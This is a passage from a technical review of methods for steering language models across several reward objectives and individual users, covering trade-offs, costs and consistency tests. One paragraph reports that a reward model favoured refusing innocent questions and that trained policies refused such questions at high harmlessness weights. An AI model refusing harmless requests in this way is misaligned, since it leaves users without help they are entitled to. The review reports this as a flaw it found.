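| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
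| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

MAESTRO clearly did best on the first two pairs, where its trade-offs were at least as good as those of policies trained separately for each set of weights. The paper's text describes MAESTRO as "comparable" to bone soups on humour, but these figures show a wide gap. Bone soups might have done better with its final extrapolation step, which Lee and colleagues left out.

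The table can't show how much the adversarial sampling contributed, since the other methods differ from MAESTRO in many ways. The comparison with fixed distributions is a better test, and it showed a modest gain for harmlessness paired with helpfulness and a substantial one for humour paired with helpfulness.

On summaries, MAESTRO and bone soups effectively tied. The two reward models for that task conflict less, ranking pairs of responses the same way 44 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for harmlessness and helpfulness. With another reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained policies differed only slightly. So a policy whose outputs barely change with the weights isn't necessarily flawed, because the objectives may leave little to trade off.

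Lee and colleagues also took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and tested it on humour and helpfulness, changing only the text about the objectives. Its range of trade-offs was four to five times as wide as that of the model before preference training, given the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to follow stated weights in general. However, both pairs include helpfulness, and their humour score is higher for brief, casual replies, so a policy could also score better on humour merely by writing less when helpfulness has a low weight. A test pair that shared no objective with the training pair would be a stronger test.

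In another test, reward models not used in training scored the existing responses. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while rewards-in-context fell far behind, presumably because it had overfitted to the reward models used in training. The new scores also showed that one of the original reward models favoured refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. On one of the two datasets, policies trained with every method gave such refusals at high harmlessness weights. No people judged the responses.

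### Training adapters together

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, return to one adapter per objective but train all the adapters in a single run. Their method, LambdaMix, multiplies each adapter's factors together and averages the products, using the reward weights $w$ as coefficients. A developer could mix separately trained adapters in the same way, but in LambdaMix the mixed model generates the training responses, and the same $w$ weights the rewards that update every adapter. The adapters are therefore trained in combination, whereas rewarded soups combine them only after training.

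The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each range is the difference between the highest and lowest average score over eleven sets of weights. A reversal is a step that raises an objective's weight but lowers its average score. There are 20 steps in total across the two objectives.

| Method | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness | Reversals |
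|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5 |
| Separately trained adapters, averaged | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 4 |
| Panacea | 0.691 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 10 |

A policy unaffected by the weights would produce about ten reversals by chance, so there is no sign that the weights influenced Panacea here. The change was even more regular on mathematics problems with formatting instructions, where there were no reversals. As the weight on correctness rose, the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter model increased from 47 to 95 per cent and its compliance with the instructions fell from 98 to 75 per cent.

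These results are useful evidence about interpolation because training covered some of the range only thinly. Karouzos and Aletras used four sets of weights: the two extremes, equal weights and one random draw. All started at equal weights and moved outwards during training. By the schedule's formula, the extremes passed 0.95 within about 25 of the 500 updates. After that, the intermediate weights on one side of the middle received almost no further training, yet average scores still changed in an orderly way. Mixing the adapters linearly probably helps, since a small change in the weights can change the parameters only slightly.

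Karouzos and Aletras also trained versions that varied only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights. Neither version covered a range wider than 0.2 on either objective, so both have to vary together for the policy to cover a wider range.

A version with both fixed at equal values covered similarly narrow ranges but reached a hypervolume of 0.820, well above the 0.776 for weights in the prompt. Almost half of LambdaMix's lead over prompting therefore comes from something other than covering more trade-offs, possibly from having two adapters instead of one. Hypervolume increases with general quality as well as range, so it shouldn't be the only measure of how well a policy adapts. With Olmo 3 7B, a system that routes between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on both tasks above.

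Prompting worked well in MAESTRO but gave weak results in the LambdaMix experiments, which used quite different prompts. MAESTRO describes each objective in words, and removing the descriptions made its extremes less distinct. The prompts in the LambdaMix experiments listed weights next to unexplained labels such as "pku_helpfulness". The base models, training methods and adapter sizes also differed, and neither paper tested the other's method, so it is still unclear whether weights work better in the prompt or in the parameters.

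### What a weighted sum can reach

All these methods score a response by a weighted sum of rewards. If every weight is positive, the policy that maximises the sum lies on the Pareto front, because raising one reward without lowering another would raise the sum. Depending on which policies are possible, some points on the front may not be best for any choice of weights.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. An unguarded answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 10, and a careful answer scores 4 on both. If a policy must always give the same response, all three are on the Pareto front, since none is at least as good as another on both objectives. But for any weights that sum to 1, the careful answer's weighted sum is 4 and the better of the other two gets at least 5, so maximising the weighted sum never selects the careful answer.

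Reinforcement learning outside language models often has this problem. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested weighted sums with eleven sets of weights, and they missed solutions in concave parts of the Pareto front, where solutions lie below a straight line between two others.

The problem disappears if the policy can choose between responses at random. A policy that gives the unguarded answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 5 on both objectives, which beats the careful answer. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that the average rewards attainable by such policies form a convex shape, without dents, so weighted sums can find the entire front.

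However, the weights don't always single out one policy. At equal weights, the unguarded answer, the refusal and every random mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 5, but even a slight change in the weights makes either the unguarded answer or the refusal the only best choice. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a corner of the attainable shape is always among the best choices for a weighted sum and the rest of the front consists of mixtures of corners.

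The KL penalty removes these ties. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that if each objective includes the penalty, every set of weights has exactly one best policy. As the weights change, that policy's results move continuously along the whole front, though not at a constant speed. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$, the three-response example gives these average scores.

| Weight on helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
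|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.84 | 8.30 | 9.55 | 9.87 | 9.98 |
| Harmlessness | 4.84 | 1.49 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 gives two thirds of the total gain in helpfulness, and raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 changes almost nothing. A user who set the weight with a slider would therefore see little change over most of its range.

Jiang and colleagues correct for this by measuring distance along the front. Let $\Phi(w)$ be the fraction of the front's length covered by the time the weight reaches $w$. To get $N+1$ evenly spaced policies, they use the weights $\Phi^{-1}(n/N)$ for $n=0,\dots,N$. When they don't know $\Phi$, they alternate between estimating it from the current policies and choosing new weights. The correction helps people who choose by looking at the results, but not someone whose true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, because the uncorrected weights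 already give that person the best policy.

### What one network can reach

The results about random policies assume that a policy can assign any probabilities to its responses. Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire front if this holds and if the network can reach the maximum of the weighted objective for every set of weights. They call both assumptions easy to satisfy, but the second is most of what one would want to prove, and an adapter with one extra direction per objective may well not satisfy it.

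Lee and colleagues use the condition that a single network comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward for every set of weights. Developers can partly check this by comparing the network with policies trained separately for a few sets of weights. The comparison gives a minimum value for $\varepsilon$, but the gap may be larger at weights that nobody checked.

One network may also be unable to represent a random mixture of two of its own policies, in which case the front would have dents again. The system can avoid this by drawing the weights at random before each response. In the example, it would use (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, averaging 5 on both objectives.

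The policy with higher average scores may not be the one the user wants. Someone who asks for a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness probably prefers a policy that always answers carefully to one that randomly either gives an unguarded answer or refuses, even though the random policy has higher average scores. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that linear functions of the rewards can't always express what users prefer.

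The main alternative is *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which maximises the smallest of the terms $w_i(J_i-z_i)$, where $J_i$ is the average reward on objective $i$ and $z_i$ is an ideal score. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocation problems, found that a smoothed version was the most robust choice for fronts with deep dents. Panacea can also train with the unsmoothed version.

This rule uses averages, so it would still favour the coin toss. With equal weights and ideal scores of 10, the coin toss scores −2.5 and the careful answer −3. Applying the rule to each response separately reverses the order, because the unguarded answer and the refusal each score −5 while the careful answer still scores −3. A developer could use this per-response score as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting policy would suit users who want every response to be balanced, but the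 product rule for combining experts would no longer apply, since it requires a weighted sum.

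## What do these methods cost to train, store and run?

Depending on the method, personalisation requires extra training runs, extra storage or extra computation for every token. The table compares the methods for $U$ users, $M$ objectives and $S$ settings of the reward weights, assuming developers train adapters on a shared base model. A *pass* is one run of the whole model to produce one token.

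| Route | Policy training runs | Storage besides the base model | To add a user | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each user | $U$ | $U$ adapters | Comparisons and a training run | 1 pass |
| Separate policy for each setting of the weights | $S$ | $S$ adapters | The weights, and a training run if the setting is new | 1 pass |
| One policy, given a user latent | 1 | One adapter, an encoder and $U$ latents | A few comparisons | 1 pass |
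| One policy, given a user embedding | 1 | One adapter and $U$ embeddings | Comparisons and further training | 1 pass |
| One policy, given a profile | 1 | One adapter and $U$ texts | The text | 1 pass, after a longer prompt |
| One policy, given reward weights | 1 | One adapter | The weights | 1 pass |
| Weight merging | $M$ | $M$ experts and the merged models in use | The weights and a merge | 1 pass |
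| Decoding-time combination | $M$ | $M$ experts | The weights | $M$ passes |
| Best-of-N sampling | 0 | Reward models | The weights | $N$ passes, plus scoring |

For most methods, the compute needed for training does not grow with the number of users. Shi and colleagues defend training one model per objective by arguing that applications usually have fewer than five objectives, while the number of different user preferences is unlimited. The number of training runs is only a rough guide to compute, though, because runs differ in length.

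### GPU hours

*Which Preferences to Train On?* compares total training time on 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPUs for a Llama 2 7B policy that trades off harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | Policies trained | GPU hours | GPU hours per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each of eleven settings | 11 | 101.94 | 9.27 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 | 9.27 |
| Bone soups | 2 | At least 18.78 | At least 9.39 |
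| Rewards-in-context | 1 | 20.12 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 8.95 |

Rewarded soups take 82 per cent less time to train than separate policies here only because they need two runs instead of eleven. With ten objectives, training one expert for each would take about 93 hours, nearly as long as the eleven separate policies. With three objectives, the experts would take 28 hours, but training a separate policy for every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 would take 66 runs and about 610 hours.

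MAESTRO, which varies the reward weights during a single run, needs about as much training as one expert. But training only one policy doesn't always save time. Rewards-in-context and Panacea each took longer to train than two experts because they use additional stages or passes through the data.

These are the developers' own figures for one model and one pair of objectives. The totals for eleven policies and for two are almost exactly proportional to the number of runs, so they presumably exclude the supervised training that the runs shared before reinforcement learning. If the total for rewards-in-context includes its own 20,000 supervised steps, the comparison puts that method at a disadvantage.

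The figures also leave out the search for good settings. Lee and colleagues found that bone soups' trade-offs collapsed for some values of $b$, the share of the reward given to each model's main objective. Testing three values on two models, with trial runs a fifth of the full length, would add about 11 hours. For MO-ODPO, they tried three learning rates, three sampling distributions and two penalty strengths. Testing all 18 combinations at nine hours each would take more than 160 hours. MAESTRO avoids part of this search by adjusting its sampling distribution during training, although Lee and colleagues used a different step size for three objectives.

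### Storage for 1,500 users

The PRISM dataset has 1,500 users, which makes it a convenient size for comparing storage. Suppose each user embedding has ten vectors of 4,096 numbers. With individual offsets, the first of Li and colleagues' two designs, the system stores one embedding per user and a generic one:

$$1{,}501\times10\times4{,}096\approx61.5\text{ million numbers}.$$

In the cluster-based design with ten components, it stores ten shared embeddings and ten weights per user:

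$$10\times10\times4{,}096+1{,}501\times10\approx0.42\text{ million numbers}.$$

The next table compares these with larger additions, assuming two bytes per number. The adapter has width 8 and corrects 64 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096.

| Stored for each user | Numbers per user | Total for 1,500 users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a 7B model | 7 billion | 21 TB |
| Adapter | 4.2 million | 12.6 GB |
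| Separate embedding | 40,960 | 123 MB |
| Weights on 100 shared components | 100 | 8.5 MB |
| Weights on ten shared components | 10 | 0.85 MB |

Li and colleagues call their user model lightweight because, with ten components on PRISM, it has far less than a tenth as many trainable parameters as the language model. The claim depends on the design, since separate embeddings for the same users take about 145 times as many parameters as this user model. The embeddings also have nearly 15 times as many parameters as the adapter in the table, so if a developer trains only an adapter of that size alongside them, most of the trainable parameters would be in the embeddings.

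Even so, 123 MB is very little storage. A million separate embeddings would take 82 GB, compared with 21 MB using ten shared components, but the system could keep most of them on disk and load only those of current users. The lack of data per user is a more serious problem. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, or about five per person, which is very little data for fitting an embedding of 40,960 numbers.

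### When is a library of experts cheaper than training for each user?

Suppose an expert costs $c_e$ to train and a separate policy for one user costs $c_u$. A library of $M$ experts becomes cheaper once the number of users exceeds

$$U^*=\frac{M\,c_e}{c_u}.$$

Shen and colleagues built libraries of between 16 and 29 experts. If every training run took the same compute, a library would take less compute than separate policies once it had more users than experts. But each expert took 100 updates to train, while each persona's separate DPO policy took only 40.

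The gap is wider when measured in responses. Training an expert used 128 new responses per update, or 12,800 in total, while a DPO run used 32 existing pairs per update, or 2,560 responses in total. The table gives the break-even number of users under each measure.

| Task | Experts | Equal cost per run | Cost measured in updates | Cost measured in responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 29 | 29 | 73 | 145 |
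| Image captions | 21 | 21 | 53 | 105 |
| Stories | 16 | 16 | 40 | 80 |

The true break-even points are probably higher, because training an expert also requires generating and scoring the responses. A service with thousands of users would clearly save computation by building the library, but a hospital department with 30 radiologists might not. Shen and colleagues' personas also often preferred the individually trained policies.

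Once the library exists, adding a user takes little compute. Shen and colleagues estimate the weights on an ordinary processor, drawing 8,000 samples from the posterior, and then merge the experts once. Replacing the base model takes a lot of compute with every method, because it requires repeating all the runs in the first table.

A single policy conditioned on reward weights would need only one training run for all these users. Adding an objective means retraining the policy, but going by the MAESTRO figures, that takes about as long as training one more expert. A run of the same length may not be enough for 29 objectives, since Lee and colleagues tested at most three.

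### Serving many users at once

To produce a token with a 7B model, a server has to read about 14 GB of weights from memory. Servers process many conversations in one batch so that they can share each read. All the users of a conditioned policy can share a batch, because they use the same weights and differ only in their inputs, but users with separate full models can't.

Adapters fall in between. The server can share the base model across a batch while applying each user's adapter separately. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of width 8 adds 0.4 per cent to the multiplications. The slowdown is at least this large, because GPUs handle many small, separate multiplications inefficiently and the server has to fetch adapters that aren't in memory. It depends on the serving software and the mix of users, so it has to be measured.

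Memory also limits how many adapters a server can keep ready. An 80 GB GPU has 66 GB left after loading the base model, enough for about 7,800 of the 8.4 MB adapters in the storage table. Conversations use some of that memory too. Llama 2 7B keeps about half a megabyte of intermediate results for each token, so 50 conversations of 1,000 tokens take 26 GB and leave room for about 4,700 adapters.

Merged experts can work in the same way, but the memory and computation they need depend on how the developer merges them. Averaging the factors of Shen and colleagues' 29 experts gives each user one more adapter of width 16. Multiplying each expert's factors before averaging can take 29 times as much memory per user. The server can also keep all 29 experts loaded and weight their corrections separately for each conversation, which requires storing only 29 coefficients per user but adds about 23 per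 cent to the multiplications for each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

Decoding-time combination takes more compute, because every expert has to process the whole text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it also takes extra memory, which they reduce by using adapters or spreading the models over several machines. With adapters, only one copy of the base model has to be loaded, but each expert still needs its own pass and its own intermediate results. When they combined a 7B model with two 13B models, every token required running 33 billion parameters, 4.7 times as many as the 7B model alone.

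Running a second expert soon takes more GPU time than training it did. If a GPU running one 7B expert generates 1,000 tokens a second, running a second expert adds a GPU hour for every 3.6 million tokens. After about 33 million tokens, or 130,000 responses of 250 tokens, the added GPU hours equal those used to train the expert. With 1,500 people each requesting ten responses a day, this would take nine days.

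Conditioning through the prompt adds less overhead. MAESTRO's instructions are about 60 words long, and a user embedding in P-DPO takes the space of ten tokens. Eight past choices, each between two 250-word responses, would add about 4,000 words for the model to process before it can answer. A server can save the intermediate results and reuse them in the user's next conversation, but this takes more memory.

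### Reward models and people's time

GPU hours for training a policy don't include the work of creating its reward models. In the MAESTRO comparison, both reward models were versions of GPT-2 that other developers had already trained. Most personalised rewards have no ready-made model, so a developer would first have to collect comparisons and train one. P-DPO still needs comparisons, but it trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model.

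Running the reward models can also take a lot of compute. For 11 of their 16 story objectives, Shen and colleagues used a 20-billion-parameter language model to score responses from a policy of about 3 billion parameters. Training those 11 experts required scoring about 140,000 responses.

Collecting a user's choices takes additional work. For radiology, Shen and colleagues generated 12,500 summaries, using 50 models and 250 reports, and drew 1,000 pairs from them. All the personas shared this pool, but each judged the pairs separately, in both orders. The budgets of 100 and 500 count only the choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed. If 70 per cent of pairs passed this test, 500 usable choices would require about 1,430 judgments, at two per pair.

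Real users make these judgments more slowly than simulated personas. If a comparison takes 30 seconds, 100 comparisons from each of 1,500 people take 1,250 hours, about twelve times the GPU hours for the eleven separate policies. Cutting the comparisons to ten per person would save 1,125 hours of people's time, while replacing the eleven policies with MAESTRO would save 93 GPU hours.

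## Does a conditioned policy behave consistently?

People who spend time telling a system what they like will expect it to apply those preferences reliably. The policy should follow a user's preferences across prompts and turns, behave equivalently when given equivalent descriptions of a user, and keep facts, reasoning and safety the same for everyone.

### How to test each requirement

| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
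|---|---|---|
| Follow the user across prompts | Keep the prompt and swap in another user's input | The other user's responses suit this user just as well |
| Follow the user across turns | Put more conversation between the preference and the question | Responses suit the user less as the conversation grows |
| Treat equivalent descriptions alike | Paraphrase the profile, or infer the latent from a different sample of the same user's choices | Responses change about as much as they would for a different user |
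| Keep facts, reasoning and safety fixed | Ask the same factual or dangerous question under different users | Correct answers or refusals depend on the user |

Let $S(u,v)$ be user $u$'s average reward when the policy receives user $v$'s input. The swap test measures the gap $S(u,u)-S(u,v)$, the average reward user $u$ loses when $v$'s input replaces their own. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, user 1's average reward is 1.67 under their own optimal policy and 0.68 under user 2's, a gap of 0.99. A policy that ignores its user input has a gap of zero.

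Such a policy would pass the paraphrase and factual tests perfectly, because nothing about the user affects its responses. A policy that mentions the user's hobby in every answer could pass the swap test, but it would use the user's profile where it is irrelevant. Developers therefore need to run the tests together. They also need to run the same input repeatedly, because a policy's responses vary even when nothing about the user has changed.

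The formula for the optimal policy suggests how training could make factual answers depend on the user. If every user's reward has the same gaps between the possible answers to a question, the optimal policy for that question is the same for all users. A small error in the personalised reward can make the optimal policies differ. Suppose the reference policy gives the correct answer 95 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. If a user's learned reward is 0.3 higher for the wrong answer and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^3$, or about 20, and the correct answer's probability falls to 49 per cent.

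### Reward models for users who disagree

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured how well personalised reward models perform and what they lose in safety and reasoning. They used three datasets but trained no policies, so their results concern only the reward signal a policy would learn from.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users dissent | Users' agreement with the majority vote |
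|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated with opposed preferences | 53,000 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | 5 human annotators | 179,000 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8, each simulated by a different reward model | 333,000 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The next table shows the percentage of choices that each of the eight methods predicted correctly, with the largest training sets.

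| Method | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Three of the user's past choices in a language model's prompt | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| One model, pooled comparisons | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| One model, user's identity written in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| VPL | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO), which learns to predict choices from a few examples | 81 | 59 | 51 |
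| Separate model for each user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| One model with learned user embeddings, as in P-DPO | 88 | 68 | 86 |

The choice of method matters most when users disagree. On P-SOUPS, learned embeddings scored 36 points higher than writing the user's identity in the prompt, which did no better than chance. On TL;DR, where the annotators mostly agree, all the methods scored within nine points of each other, except for putting past choices in the prompt. On Personal-LLM, VPL's accuracy equalled the pooled model's for each of the eight users, as would happen if its posterior had collapsed.

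A model can have good average accuracy and still serve one user poorly. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority on only 33 per cent of pairs. The model with learned embeddings predicted 57 per cent of this user's choices, while a separate model predicted 71 per cent. Sharing a model across users also required enough data. With 1,000 P-SOUPS comparisons, learned embeddings reached only 55 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent for separate models. GPO adapted to new Personal-LLM users with 30 comparisons each, reaching 83 per cent accuracy.

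To measure side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on each dataset. They tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one is clearly better. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: safety | Reasoning | TL;DR: safety | Reasoning | P-SOUPS: safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
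| Before further training | 92 | 84 | 92 | 84 | 92 | 84 |
| Pooled comparisons | 83 | 75 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 58 |
| User's identity in the prompt | 83 | 75 | 93 | 83 | 70 | 54 |
| Separate model for each user | 88 | 83 | 93 | 84 | 82 | 77 |

The pooled model lost more than the separate ones on every dataset, so personalisation is unlikely to be the main cause of what the paper calls a "personalization tax". Further training on preferences that have little to do with safety is a more likely cause, and contradictory labels seem to make the losses worse. The abstract mentions safety losses of up to 20 per cent, but the largest safety loss for separate models in these figures is 10 points. The separate models' accuracy on ordinary chat did fall by 20 points on P-SOUPS, from 96 to 76.

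It is unclear how much this would affect a policy. A reward model that wrongly scores unsafe responses above safe ones does harm only if the policy sometimes generates unsafe responses during training, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy then moves towards them.

### Does the policy lose track of the user?

In a long conversation, a policy may stop using the information it has about the user, or the system may wrongly revise that information. Most measurements of the first problem tested only prompting. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) stated a preference, inserted unrelated conversation, and then asked a question to which a generic answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns, most of the models, which date from 2024, followed the preference less than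 10 per cent of the time.

The models often still had the information but didn't apply it. On restaurant questions after ten turns, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 7 to 91 per cent and o1-preview's from 50 to 98. After 300 turns, o1-preview still scored 98 per cent with the reminder, but Gemini scored only 5. Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model on their benchmark improved its accuracy, including in longer conversations.

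Newer models have the same weakness. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-5 the histories of 100 synthetic users, again using only prompting. Scores fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They also fell when the total length stayed the same but more of the irrelevant conversation came after the preference. Models had more trouble applying a preference to a new subject, such as inferring that someone who likes cruelty-free cosmetics would want eco-friendly cleaning products.

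The decline needn't continue for ever. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that departures from the user's original instructions levelled off, and that reminders lowered the level. This is compatible with the results above, since departures can level off at a point where the model almost never follows the preference. Storing preferences outside the conversation may help. In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025), irrelevant turns lowered accuracy by 6 per cent for a method with a stored profile, 13 per cent for retrieval and 20 per cent for methods that reason over the conversation.

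Conditioned policies may differ in how well they resist this. A soft prompt works only through attention, so its effect could weaken as the conversation gets longer, while an adapter changes the computation at every token. Testing both on the same long conversations would show whether this difference affects consistency.

### Drift in trained policies

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the paper on personalised agents, compared trained policies directly in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, using Llama-3.2-3B. They tested the policies on ALOE, in which users reveal their preferences gradually, and on PersonaChat, which covers unfamiliar personal attributes. GPT-5.1 judged how well the responses suited the user.

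| Method | ALOE | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0 | 42.0 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 37.7 | 42.9 |
| Supervised training | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| DPO | 64.3 | 51.3 |
| RLPA, an earlier method that models the user's changing profile | 75.8 | 65.1 |
| CORE, their own method | 82.9 | 76.5 |

DPO nearly tripled the original model's score on ALOE but added only nine points on PersonaChat, where prompting the original model to criticise and revise its answers did better, scoring 62.4. Preference training can therefore help a policy follow familiar kinds of preference without making it equally good at following new ones.

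CORE addresses the risk that the system wrongly revises what it knows about the user. It keeps a probability distribution $b$ over the possible values of each attribute, such as diet. At each turn it decides whether to commit new evidence, defer a decision or ignore the evidence. If it commits, the update is

$$b_t(v)\propto b_{t-1}(v)\,e^{g\,\Delta_t(v)},$$

where $\Delta_t(v)$ measures how strongly the latest turn supports value $v$, and $g$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. Otherwise $g$ is zero.

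Suppose the system assigns a 90 per cent probability to a user being vegetarian. The user then orders meat for friends several times, and the system scores each order 1 higher under "not vegetarian" than under "vegetarian". With $g=1$, "not vegetarian" becomes more probable after three such orders, and with $g=0.2$ it takes eleven. If the system correctly treats the orders as irrelevant to the user's own diet, "vegetarian" remains more probable however many there are.

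To test this, Zhang and colleagues built PERSIST, in which conversations establish a preference, add ambiguous remarks and then apply pressure, such as appeals to authority or urgency. CORE scored 80.8 for recalling the original preference and 76.4 for resisting blind compliance, while RLPA scored 71.9 and 66.1. CORE still updated at once when users clearly stated a lasting change, but it waited for confirmation of tentative ones. It wrongly committed evidence 20.9 per cent of the time when the pressure came before it had learned the user's preference, compared with 11.6 per cent afterwards.

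Only part of CORE's advantage comes from controlling updates. Without the decision to commit, defer or ignore, it scored 78.8 on ALOE, still three points above RLPA. CORE's training also used labels for the correct decisions, which are much harder to obtain from real users than from constructed conversations. People who held complete conversations with both systems rated CORE 11.7 per cent higher than RLPA on average, mostly for consistency and handling of ambiguity.

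### The same preference in different words

A system may respond differently to the same preference depending on how the user expresses it. Guo and colleagues expressed each preference in four ways: a direct statement, an explicit mention within a conversation, a hint through style such as a metaphor, and feedback on experiences spread over several sessions. Models followed direct statements best and did noticeably worse with hints and feedback.

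A hint is weaker evidence than a statement, so some caution is reasonable and this isn't a pure paraphrase test. The results show why the swap test has to accompany it. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini varied most with the wording. Guo and colleagues suggest that weaker models varied less because they made so little use of preferences that the wording hardly mattered.

As a stricter test, a developer can reword a profile without changing its meaning, or reorder its sentences, and compare how much the responses change with how much they change between users. Systems that infer the user from choices need a similar check with two samples of the same person's choices, because the sample can also affect the merge coefficients. Training on varied wordings of each profile should make the policy more consistent. FSPO does something similar by drawing new examples of a user's choices during training.

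### Personalisation where nobody needs it

Most questions have nothing to do with most of a user's preferences. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems leave out personal information when it isn't relevant. Its 1,700 test items were written from the long conversation histories of 20 people. It compares models with and without memory systems, which store facts about the user and add them to the prompt. It again tests prompting rather than trained policies. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, and higher scores are better. The last column comes from a separate test of how well each system recalls facts from the conversations.

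| Memory system | Leaving out irrelevant personal information | Resisting the user's false statements | Recalling past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.0 | – |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 38.6 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.8 | 56.8 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 39.2 | 77.9 |

Across all the models, memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since a system without memory has no personal information to mention. The fall in resistance to false statements is more informative, because correcting a factual error requires no personal information.

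A memory system can personalise too much even when its recall is poor. Mem0 recalled far less than simple retrieval but inserted more irrelevant information. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved entries even for unrelated questions, and that models attended more than twice as much to each memory token as to each question token. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark built from records of people's online activity, tests personalisation and over-personalisation together, so a model can't score well by using the profile everywhere.

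### Different facts for different users

A user's history can also change answers to factual questions. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) define a personalisation-induced hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly without the user's history. Their benchmark, PFQABench, has 500 factual questions and 500 that require knowledge of the user. They tested only prompting, using four ways of adding the history and three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

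With the history in the prompt, factual accuracy ranged from 8.8 to 40.4 per cent. Sun and colleagues matched the questions to the users' earlier conversations, so these figures don't represent ordinary accuracy. Accuracy fell in all three models as the researchers included more of the history, which is better evidence that the history has an effect. Their definition of hallucination counts only right answers that become wrong. If a profile turns 30 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right, they count 30 hallucinations, but the net loss is five right answers.

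They also simulated the effect on learning. Small language models queried larger ones about facts they could not supply themselves, then answered a test question. The small models that queried a personalised model were 10.5 per cent less accurate on average. People may be better or worse than these simulated learners at noticing errors.

### Switching personalisation off

Sun and colleagues' remedy, factuality-preserving personalised steering (FPPS), is designed to detect harmful personalisation inside the model. It chooses the layer where the user's history most affects the probability of correct answers, and a small classifier uses that layer to estimate the risk that the history is distorting a fact. If the estimated risk is high, FPPS subtracts the history's effect on the model's internal state. If it is low, FPPS makes a small adjustment towards or away from personalisation.

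This version raised factual accuracy to between 58.0 and 85.2 per cent and lowered accuracy on personal questions by at most 3.6 points. The adjustment alone usually did little, so most of the gain came from removing the history's effect. A useful comparison would be a simpler system that classifies the question and leaves the profile out when it isn't needed. The classifier's task is probably easier here than in ordinary conversation, where one question may need both facts and personal context, as when someone with an allergy asks for advice on a drug.

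### Can training keep the shared behaviour fixed?

The *user-agnostic term* in P-DPO's loss, which trains the generic embedding, may also help the shared parameters retain what most people want. But it doesn't constrain the individual embeddings, so any of them could still change the policy's answer to a factual question. The best reward model in Dong and colleagues' accuracy comparison used this term, but their safety and reasoning results don't include that model. A developer could add a more direct term that penalises differences between the personalised and generic policies only on factual and safety prompts.

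Another option is to add a shared reward for accuracy or safety to the personalised one. In their paper on personalised agents, Zhang and colleagues calculate the two separately before combining them:

$$A_{\text{total}}=w_{\text{base}}A_{\text{base}}+w_{\text{pers}}A_{\text{pers}}.$$

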